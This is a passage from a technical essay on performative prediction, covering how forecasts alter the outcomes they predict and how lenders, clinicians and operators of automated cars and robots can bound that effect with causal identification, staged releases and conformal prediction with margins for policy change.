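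More records won't help, because the prediction is always exactly twice x. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if the prediction is a fixed function of a person's features, nobody can work out its effect from the records without further assumptions.

They also calculate how large the resulting error must be. Let α be the strength of the prediction's effect, which is 0.5 here. Suppose the lender has unlimited data and fits the best possible model of default from x alone, while the old predictor f is in use. It then switches to a new predictor f′. Each applicant's default rate moves by α(f′ − f), and the fitted model misses all of that movement. Under squared loss, its average loss therefore rises by exactly

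α²d²,

where d² is the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. For other losses that curve upwards at a rate of at least μ, the rise is at least (μ/2)α²d². It is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two predictors agree. In the example, the predictions differ by 5 points, so the error is 2.5 points.

A verifier could use the formula to decide how far a new model's predictions may differ from the old model's. If it can tolerate a typical error of 1 point and α is at most 0.5, the predictions may typically differ by up to 2 points. But the verifier needs an upper limit on α, which it cannot get from the records.

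### Variation that separates the causes

The lender can learn α if its predictions have varied in ways that x does not account for. In that case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues fit a second model that takes both the person's features and the prediction as inputs. This requires logged predictions, which they found in few benchmark datasets. In their simulations, based on census income data, adding the prediction made the results worse when it was a fixed linear function of the features, because the second model attributed everything to the prediction, as in the middle row of the table.

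Random variation avoids this. Suppose applicants with x = 5 receive a prediction of either 9% or 11%, chosen at random. The two groups then default at rates of 9.5% and 10.5%, so a 2-point difference in predictions produces a 1-point difference in default rates, which gives α = 0.5. Estimating α with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 90,000 such applicants. With predictions of 5% and 15% it would take about 3,600, but the lender would be charging very different rates to people with identical records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation prevents lenders from charging such different rates.

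Randomisation gives reliable answers only about predictions that the old model sometimes made for similar people. For other predictions, the lender has to assume how people's responses vary with the prediction, for example that the relationship is a straight line.

In some cases the lender can measure the response without random assignment. If it labels applicants above a cut-off as high risk, those just above and just below it are almost identical, so a jump in default at the cut-off measures the effect of the label. Applying the result to people far from the cut-off assumes that the label affects everyone equally. The comparison fails if people can manipulate scores to cross the cut-off, as Colombian officials did with households' welfare scores.

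Alternatively, the lender's model may be more complicated than the relation it describes. Suppose the model predicts x + 0.1x², while x by itself raises default along a straight line. Any curve in the default rates must then come from the predictions, and its size gives α. But if x by itself also raises default along a curve, the lender will wrongly attribute that curve to the predictions and cannot detect the mistake from the same records.

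All these designs assume that people respond to the prediction they personally receive. But pedestrians respond to the rule the car follows, so if a car randomly chooses whether to give way at each encounter, the operator learns only how people behave under one rule, for example c = 0.3. To learn the response map, the operator has to run different rules in different places or at different times, and give people a chance to notice them.

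### Staged releases

Each release is costly, so it matters how much the operator can learn from it about policies it has not tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a bound for this purpose, from work by Jagadeesan and colleagues. The loss of an untried model, on the data it would bring about, is at most

its loss on data already collected + L_z ε × (its distance from the model that produced those data),

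where ε is the sensitivity and L_z, as before, limits how fast the loss can change with the data. The operator can calculate the first part without deploying anything. The second part allows for how far people's behaviour might move. A similar lower bound lets the operator discard some bad models without ever trying them.

Suppose somebody can justify a sensitivity of at most 0.16 at the crossing, meaning that the share who step out rises by no more than 16 points as c goes from 0 to 1. In a trial at c = 0.1, 2.4% step out. The share at c = 0.2 is then at most 4%, but the bound at c = 1 is about 17%, which is no use to a verifier.

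A series of releases also complicates the statistics, because sampling error in one round carries over into the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) splits the error after each round into new sampling error and error inherited from earlier rounds. In the coin example, each round inherits only a quarter of the previous round's error. If it inherited nine-tenths, as in the earlier example of retraining on small samples, a 95% confidence interval based only on the latest round's sampling error would contain the stable value only about 61% of the time.

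Gao and colleagues correct the interval using an estimate of the local sensitivity, which they get by making small changes to the deployed model and measuring how the data shift. They had in mind settings such as public policy, where only a few releases may be feasible. The estimate describes small changes around the current policy, so a verifier would need further assumptions to use it for a very different policy.

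An operator that only wants a stable model may need far fewer releases. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a method that needs exponentially fewer releases than earlier methods and lets people's response change abruptly, though it requires a convex loss. The operator would still not know how people respond to most other policies.

### Fitting a response model that may be wrong

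Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, combine trial deployments with an assumed form for how people respond. The operator deploys a varied set of predictors, often chosen at random, and records the data that follow each one. It then fits a simple response model to these data and calculates which predictor would do best if that model were correct. Lin and Zrnic study whether this helps when the response model is wrong.

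One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast θ. With illustrative numbers, the probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ². The operator wrongly assumes it is linear, 0.5 + βθ. With plenty of data from forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fit is β = 0.25.

| Method | Forecast | True probability | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining until stable | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.228 |
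| Optimising against the wrong response model | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.219 |
| True optimum | 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The wrong response model leads to a lower loss than retraining, but not to the lowest possible loss. Lin and Zrnic prove that the excess is at most twice the sum of two errors, one from the model's wrong form and one from limited data. In the example, the error from the wrong form is at most 0.05, so with unlimited data the excess is at most 0.10. The actual excess is 0.019.

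With an assumed form for how people respond, the error from limited data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data. Without an assumed form, the error shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)) for a model with d parameters. With ten parameters, halving that error takes about 2,000 times the data. In simulations, the method with a wrong response model quickly reached a small, permanent error, while the method with no response model improved slowly.

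A verifier needs the fitted response model more than the optimised predictor, and a low average loss does not make that response model safe to use. Lin and Zrnic show that if a fraction p of the population behaves arbitrarily and everyone else follows the response model, the excess loss is at most 4p times the largest possible loss, plus the error from limited data. Many businesses would accept that bound at p = 2%. At the crossing, however, the same p would make a predicted share of 3% compatible with a true share of 4.9%, and the proof would fail.

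The method works best when the trial policies vary widely, but some of them may be policies the verifier most wants to avoid. Lin and Zrnic also say that it may be of limited use to an operator with little prior knowledge of how people respond.

### When the response is already in the data

A trial changes the people it studies, and an operator who forgets this can count the same response twice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models that doctors use to predict heart attacks and strokes.

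A patient cannot learn from an ordinary risk model what treatment would do. In one example, the model puts the ten-year risk for Jane, a 65-year-old with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140, at 17.7% with blood-pressure drugs and 15.3% without them, as if the drugs were harmful. A common remedy is to fix the drugs' effect at a value taken from clinical trials, which changes her estimated risk to 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without.

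She starts the treatment and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The same model now gives a risk of 11.1% with the drugs and 15.0% without. This counts the drugs' benefit twice, once through the treatment and once through the lower blood pressure it caused. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to use her blood pressure from before treatment, which leaves both risks unchanged from the first visit. When there are many possible treatments, they combine an ordinary prediction from the first visit with a separate causal calculation for whatever has changed since.

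The combined model was well calibrated when tested on the records of 4 million people in the UK. But the outcomes used in that test had been adjusted using the same treatment effects that were built into the model, so the test could not show whether those effects were right. A check with different assumptions suggested that the model was miscalibrated, but it relied heavily on a small part of the data.

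An operator at the crossing can make the same mistake. Suppose a trial at c = 0.3 finds that 3.3% of people step out, and the engineers treat this figure as the baseline. If they add the 1.3 points that their response model predicts for c = 0.3, they get 4.6% and reject a safe car. Here the mistake makes the risk look too high, whereas in Jane's case it makes her risk look too low.

### Predictions as interventions

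Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI system whose design distinguishes observing from acting. The system, called the Predictor, estimates the probabilities of statements about the world from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. They treat a published prediction as an intervention, an event that somebody causes from outside, and write it with the operator do( ).

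A published forecast can influence readers and also be evidence about the situation it describes. If a well-informed analyst forecasts a run on a bank, the bank was probably already in trouble. If somebody sets the published probability of a run to 70% regardless of the bank's condition, readers may still panic, but the figure is not evidence that the bank was in trouble beforehand. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that an intervention change only the Predictor's estimates of the future.

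The Predictor then has no fixed-point problem. It can answer "how likely is a run if we publish 70%?" for every figure, and each answer depends only on the fixed data and its prior beliefs. The problem appears when someone has to decide which figure to publish. That job belongs to separate code, called the Scaffold, which looks for a figure q that satisfies

q = the Predictor's probability of the event, given do(publish q).

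In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. The Scaffold chooses among them using written rules that people can audit, and those rules could favour the 10% forecast as the safest. If no forecast qualifies, the Scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to qualifying, or publish nothing. Any outcomes are added to the dataset for a later training run.

This arrangement removes the Predictor's incentive to steer people, but it does not provide information about how they will respond. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. They also assume that the mechanisms behind future events are the same as those behind past ones, which is a much safer assumption about physics than about pedestrians' behaviour. With records from c = 0 alone, an ideal Predictor would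 have to spread its probability over very different shares at c = 1. This would correctly reflect its uncertainty, but the verifier would still have to reject the car.

### What a pilot misses

As in the earlier model of pedestrians' beliefs, a setting can pass a trial and later break the limit if the trial ends before people have learned how the car behaves. The operator could extrapolate from a few early measurements, but the result would be very uncertain. In that model, the share at c = 0.3 is 2.0% at the start, 3.6% after 10 encounters and 4.1% after 20, and it approaches 4.4% in the long run. If each of the first three figures came from 5,000 encounters, its standard error would be 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, about half the rise between 10 and 20 encounters.

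Some responses depend on how many people a system reaches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of traffic forecasts, which alter traffic far more when millions of drivers use them than when a few do. Suppose pedestrians cannot tell automated cars from others, so they respond to the average vehicle. If 2% of vehicles always give way and the rest drive as before, c averages 0.02 and the share of pedestrians who step out rises from 2% to only 2.16%, compared with 10% if all vehicles always gave way. To detect the smaller rise reliably, the operator would need about 125,000 encounters before the trial and as many during it.

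Other responses do not appear in a small trial. At the German petrol stations, margins rose only when both competitors adopted pricing software, so a trial at a single station would have shown no harm. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses the effects of one person's prediction on other people. Operators can measure some of these effects by randomising whole towns, as Mexico did with villages for its school subsidy. But there are far fewer towns than people, which makes the estimates less precise, and no town-level trial will show how a national regulator or a whole industry would react.

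A trial can also cause the harm it is meant to measure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest borrowing constrained exploration methods from safe reinforcement learning, but leave this to future work. At the crossing the danger is modest. A trial of 9,000 encounters at c = 0.6, which exceeds the limit, would cause an expected 0.24 collisions, while the limit allows 0.18. But publishing a 90% forecast of a bank run to see how depositors react could start the run that day.

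The operator can sometimes reduce the harm during the trial, for example by using the slow backup described earlier. But people may step out more readily in front of a slower car, so the trial might overestimate the share who would step out in front of the faster one.

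## Can a guarantee be carried from one policy to the next?

A trial shows how people respond to one policy, but an operator who wants to improve a system needs a guarantee for the next one. Researchers in robot motion planning approach this problem with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to construct a region that will contain the next outcome with a stated probability. Their recent work adds an allowance for how much people's behaviour might change when the robot's does.

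### From past errors to a safe distance

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to steer a car among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and conformal prediction gives a limit on its likely error. Suppose the engineers have 99 recordings of pedestrians that they did not use to train the network. For each recording, they measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions at some moment, then sort the 99 distances. The 90th smallest is the radius of the region around the predicted position, and a new pedestrian will be inside that region with a probability of at least 90%.

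The guarantee follows from ranking the new pedestrian's error together with the 99 old ones. If all 100 people come from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it cannot exceed the 90th smallest old error. The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, though a poor network produces a larger radius.

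The planner then looks for the best route that stays at least the required distance plus the radius away from every predicted position. To make the guarantee cover the whole route, Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted risk among the time steps. A total risk of 10% over 20 steps leaves 0.5% for each step, which requires at least 199 recordings. They tested the planner in a driving simulator at a junction full of pedestrians.

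They also explicitly assume that the car's actions do not change the distribution of the pedestrians' paths. They consider this roughly true of a car that drives conservatively and in a socially acceptable way, and they left changes in behaviour to later work. The assumption is plausible for a single encounter, but over months it could be badly wrong, because pedestrians learn to step in front of the most conservative car, the one that always gives way.

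Once the policy changes, the new pedestrian's error no longer comes from the same distribution as the recorded errors, so the argument about ranks fails. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which larger errors are steadily rarer, and 90% of them are below 1.2 metres. If the new policy adds 0.3 metres to everyone's error, a radius of 1.2 metres covers only 82% of people.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated three vehicles that each calculated such a radius once and then began to use it. The vehicles reacted to each other's new behaviour, and 40.4% of positions fell outside the predicted regions, compared with a target of 10%. Measuring again gives a new radius, but the planner then produces another policy, and the other vehicles react to that too.

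### A margin for the change of policy

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) break this circle in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* with a method that proceeds in rounds and allows for the reaction in advance.

1. Start with a radius so wide that the resulting policy is certainly safe enough.
2. Run the policy many times and record the prediction errors.
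3. Calculate the radius that the current policy needs.
4. Add a margin for how far people could move in response to the planned change of policy.
5. Plan a new policy with the new radius, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 needs a correction. The ordinary conformal guarantee is an average over all the samples that the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky sample can give a radius that is too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want to be confident about the sample they have, so they aim for a lower risk than the permitted one:

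usable risk = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here α is the permitted risk, δ is the chance of an unlucky sample, and n is the number of runs. With a permitted risk of 10%, 95% confidence and 1,000 runs, the square root is 0.039 and the usable risk falls to about 6.1%, so the engineers take the 939th smallest error instead of the 900th.

| Runs | Usable risk | Error that sets the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.007% | the largest |
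| 200 | 1.3% | 198th smallest |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 939th smallest |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 9,123rd smallest |

With fewer than 150 runs, the usable risk is negative and there is no bound. The formula is part of the reason so many runs are needed. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses exact binomial probabilities instead, and by its rule 29 runs would be enough for a bound. With 1,000 runs, the rule would pick roughly the 916th smallest error.

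Smaller risks require many more runs. If the region alone had to keep the risk at the crossing's limit of 2 in 100,000, the exact rule would need about 150,000 runs in every round and the formula 3.7 billion. But the region isn't the only protection, because the car fails to stop for only 1 in 2,000 of the people who step out. The proof can therefore allow surprises in 4% of encounters, which requires 74 runs under the exact rule.

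The 95% confidence also applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, an operator should allow for about one in which the radius is too small. To be 95% confident in all 20 rounds at once, with 1,000 runs in each, the operator would have to work with a usable risk of 4.5%.

Step 4 uses a sensitivity constant, β, which is the furthest that a pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in the car's controls. Suppose the measured radius is 1.2 metres, the new plan changes the car's speed by at most 0.6 metres per second at any moment, and each metre per second moves a pedestrian by at most 0.5 metres. The new radius is

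1.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 metres.

If a pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.3 metres, the pedestrian ends up at most 0.3 metres further from the prediction, so a radius of 1.5 metres covers everyone a radius of 1.2 metres covered before.

The new plan depends on the new radius, though, and the radius depends on the plan. One way out is to try a series of radii, plan a route for each, and stop at the smallest radius that is large enough for its own plan. A faster way assumes a limit L on how much the planner changes the controls for each metre of radius. Let r be the current radius, q the measured one, and κ = βL. The new radius r′ must satisfy

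r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

When q is below r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). When q is above r, it is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), if κ is below 1. In the example, if L is 0.5 and the first radius was 2.7 metres, κ is 0.25 and the first formula gives (1.2 + 0.675)/1.25 = 1.5 again.

Suppose pedestrians swerve more when the car passes closer, so that the radius needed is 1.74 − 0.2r. The table shows what the margin adds by comparing the method with adopting each measured radius. It ignores sampling error.

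| Round | Radius used, with margin | Radius needed | Radius used, no margin | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 2.70 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.45 |

Both settle near 1.45 metres, but without the margin the radius is 30 centimetres too small in the second round and slightly too small in the fourth.

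### Results in simulation

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and one pedestrian over five seconds. The pedestrian walks at half a metre per second and moves away when the car comes near. A simple predictor stands in for the network and deliberately ignores this reaction. With 1,000 runs per round, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, and the region still contained the pedestrian's path at the 90% target rate. When they dropped the margin and adopted each measured radius, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius had settled. A radius of about 0.54 metres, calculated once and never updated, also gave almost no coverage.

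The second test had one quadcopter flying among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one update and to about 1 metre after five, which let the quadcopter fly a straighter path to its goal. There were no collisions under this method or the three rival methods. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had trained together to avoid collisions, so their behaviour hardly changed with how cautious their neighbour was. The test therefore shows that the method can remove excess caution, but provides little evidence about whether the margin was necessary.

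The radii are guaranteed to approach a stable value only if κ is below one-third, because the bound on their distance from that value is multiplied by 2κ/(1 − κ) in each round. This factor is two-thirds at κ = 0.25, but it is 3 at κ = 0.6, the value used in the quadcopter test. The radius settled in that test anyway, and the theory does not explain why. Each round's safety guarantee does not depend on convergence, so this gap does not affect the proof of safety.

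The other difficult case is handling five neighbours at once. The researchers calculated a radius for each neighbour and used the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for any one neighbour, but the chance that at least one of the five moves outside the radius could in principle reach 50%. In the simulation, coverage stayed above 90%.

Cherenson and Panagou avoid this problem in their version for cooperating robots by giving each mission a single score. With five robots and one permitted failure, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors, so it does not matter how strongly the robots' errors depend on each other. In one simulation, six drones carried a heavy load together, and the regions held in 99.9% of missions for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. In another, robots moved in formation around obstacles. Without the margin for policy changes,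 coverage fell below the target and fewer robots avoided the obstacles.

Cherenson and Panagou could calculate the sensitivity constants for the load-sharing drones because they had written the rules that the drones follow, whereas nobody has equivalent rules for a pedestrian. They checked the constants by replaying the same mission, with the same random events, under different margins.

### A guarantee that holds only at the end

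Binny and Dixit also measure, update and measure again, but they leave out the margin, and their guarantee applies at the point where the radii stop changing. As with retraining, this point exists and the rounds converge to it if each round's reaction is weaker than the change that caused it. To keep the rounds steady, they move the radius only 80% or 90% of the way to each new measurement.

Their abstract reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. With three vehicles, the success rate rose by 8.5 percentage points, from 88.5% with one-off calibration to 97.0% with the variant that also retrained the predictor in every round. Without retraining, the success rate was 87.5%, slightly lower than with one-off calibration.

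With two vehicles, the one-off calibration was too cautious instead. Its regions missed only 0.3% of positions when the target allowed 15%, and the vehicle sometimes got stuck as a result. Repeated calibration raised the success rate from 90.5% to about 97%. So a guarantee based on old behaviour can be too loose or too strict, depending on how the others react.

Before the last round the guarantee does not hold, as the figures for three vehicles with retraining show.

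| Round | Runs with a collision | Positions outside the regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2% | no regions yet |
| 1 | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 7.1% |

In round 0 the vehicles ignored each other, and more than half the runs ended in a collision. That is acceptable in a simulator, where an operator could run the early rounds, but the final radius would then be right for simulated people rather than real ones. An operator could also wrongly conclude that the system had settled. When Binny and Dixit let the variant without retraining continue past its stopping point at round 4 with three vehicles, the radii began to change again, which suggests an unstable fixed point.

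### People who switch

The margin of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues requires every person's path to change smoothly with the policy. This holds if a pedestrian moves a little further from a passing car, but not if she decides to step out instead of waiting. Let c again measure how readily the car gives way, and suppose that the share of people who step out rises by 8 percentage points as c goes from 0 to 1. If c rises by 0.0125, 1 pedestrian in 1,000 switches, and three seconds later she may be 3 metres from where she would have been. The average pedestrian has moved only 3 millimetres, but β has to cover the one who switched, so it must be at least 3/0.0125 = 240. For half the change in c it must be at least 480, and it grows without limit as the change shrinks.

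A method can allow for switching if it assumes limits on how many people switch and how far the others move. Conformal methods that Liviu Aolaritei and colleagues published in 2025 allow for both. Suppose at most 0.8% of pedestrians switch and the rest move by at most 0.3 metres. With 1,000 runs, the engineers lower the usable risk from 6.1% to 5.3%, take the 947th smallest error, and add 0.3 metres.

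Performative risk control, which Victor Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the counterpart for classifiers. It adjusts a model's decision threshold in rounds and aims to keep the average error within a limit throughout. They tried it on predictions of loan default. Suppose a lender wants at most 5% of applicants to receive a loan and then default, and can find out afterwards who would have repaid. It currently lends to applicants who score at least 80. On the records collected at that threshold, a threshold of 76 would have led to 2.6% bad loans. With 10,000 records, sampling error could add 1.2 percentage points. If applicants' reactions add at most 0.3 percentage points for each point the threshold moves, the four-point move could add another 1.2. The total is 5.0%, so the lender may move to 76, collect new records there and repeat the calculation.

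Here individuals can jump from one side of the threshold to the other, because the limit applies to an average, which can change smoothly even when individuals change abruptly. The same reasoning applies to the crossing, where the proof holds if at most 4% step out. Suppose the operator can again justify a sensitivity of 0.16, or 16 points as c goes from 0 to 1. Since 2% stepped out under the old traffic, there are 2 points to spare, and c can safely rise to 2/16 = 0.125. The operator runs that setting, measures the share who step out, and calculates the next step. If people follow the logit curve used earlier, the rounds go as follows.

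| Round | Setting c | Share measured | Next setting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 2.5% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 2.9% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 3.5% | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 3.7% | 0.39 |

The settings approach the true limit of 0.42 without passing it, and the operator does not need to know the shape of the curve. With 10,000 encounters per round and an allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence, the settings would stop rising at about 0.37, still well above the 0.25 that the earlier straight-line bound allowed.

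Every measurement has to wait until people's habits have settled. If that takes a year, the operator reaches 0.37 after about five years. The sensitivity also has to be right from the first step. If people respond quickly at first and slowly later, as in the earlier square-root example, the share at c = 0.125 is 4.8%, and the second round already breaks the limit.

### Where the constant and the first policy come from

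Whether the guarantee carries over therefore depends on the sensitivity constant, β. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive β from limits on how strongly the car and the pedestrian react at each moment, but they warn that the resulting value can be far too cautious. If small differences in a pedestrian's position grow by 10% at each step, the total over 50 steps is about 1,160 times the effect of a single step, compared with 50 times if the differences stay the same size.

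They suggest estimating β from data instead. The engineers plan routes for a range of radii, record how people move under each, and take the steepest change between any two. Under some conditions the result is a valid upper bound with a known confidence, and the chance that the bound is wrong adds to the chance of an unlucky sample. This is easy in a simulator, but on a street somebody would have to try the small radii before knowing whether they were safe. The comparison is also meant to be between the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two policies, which isn't possible on a street because a real encounter can't be repeated.

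Choosing the first policy raises a milder version of the same problem. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say that engineers can usually find a radius large enough to be valid for any policy the car might follow. This is true for a pedestrian, since someone walking at up to 2 metres per second cannot get more than 10 metres away in five seconds. But a car that had to stay 10 metres from every pedestrian could not drive through most towns, because its planner would find no route. Cherenson and Panagou's robots return to their first margin whenever no new one meets the conditions, so that margin has to be safe in every round, including after the others have adapted.

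All the evidence comes from simulations without human participants, in which pedestrians, vehicles and robots follow programmed or trained rules. The simulated pedestrian in the car test reacts to the car in front of her, but she remembers nothing from earlier runs, and her intentions are drawn from the same distribution each time. The margin covers her reactions within a single encounter, but makes no allowance for a commuter whose intentions have changed after watching the car give way fifty times. The next round of measurements will detect that change, but until then the car will drive with a radius calculated for people who were not yet used to it.
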